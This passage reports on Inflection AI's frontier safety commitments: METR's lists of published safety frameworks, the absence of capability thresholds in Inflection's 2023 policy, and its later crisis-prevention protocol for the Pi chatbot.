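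METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Inflection among six companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not yet published a framework. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), still current in November 2026, lists twelve companies with published policies, and Inflection is not one of them.

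METR does not count Inflection's frontier safety policy of October 2023, which predates the Seoul summit. Most of the policies it does count set thresholds, which are specific dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, that would require new safeguards. Inflection wrote that it would not launch a model that failed its evaluations, but it set no such thresholds.

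The company has since published some safety material, at least partly because the law requires it. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* describes how Pi responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and cites a California law on companion chatbots. In it, Inflection says it runs its own safety benchmarks and evaluations on its models.
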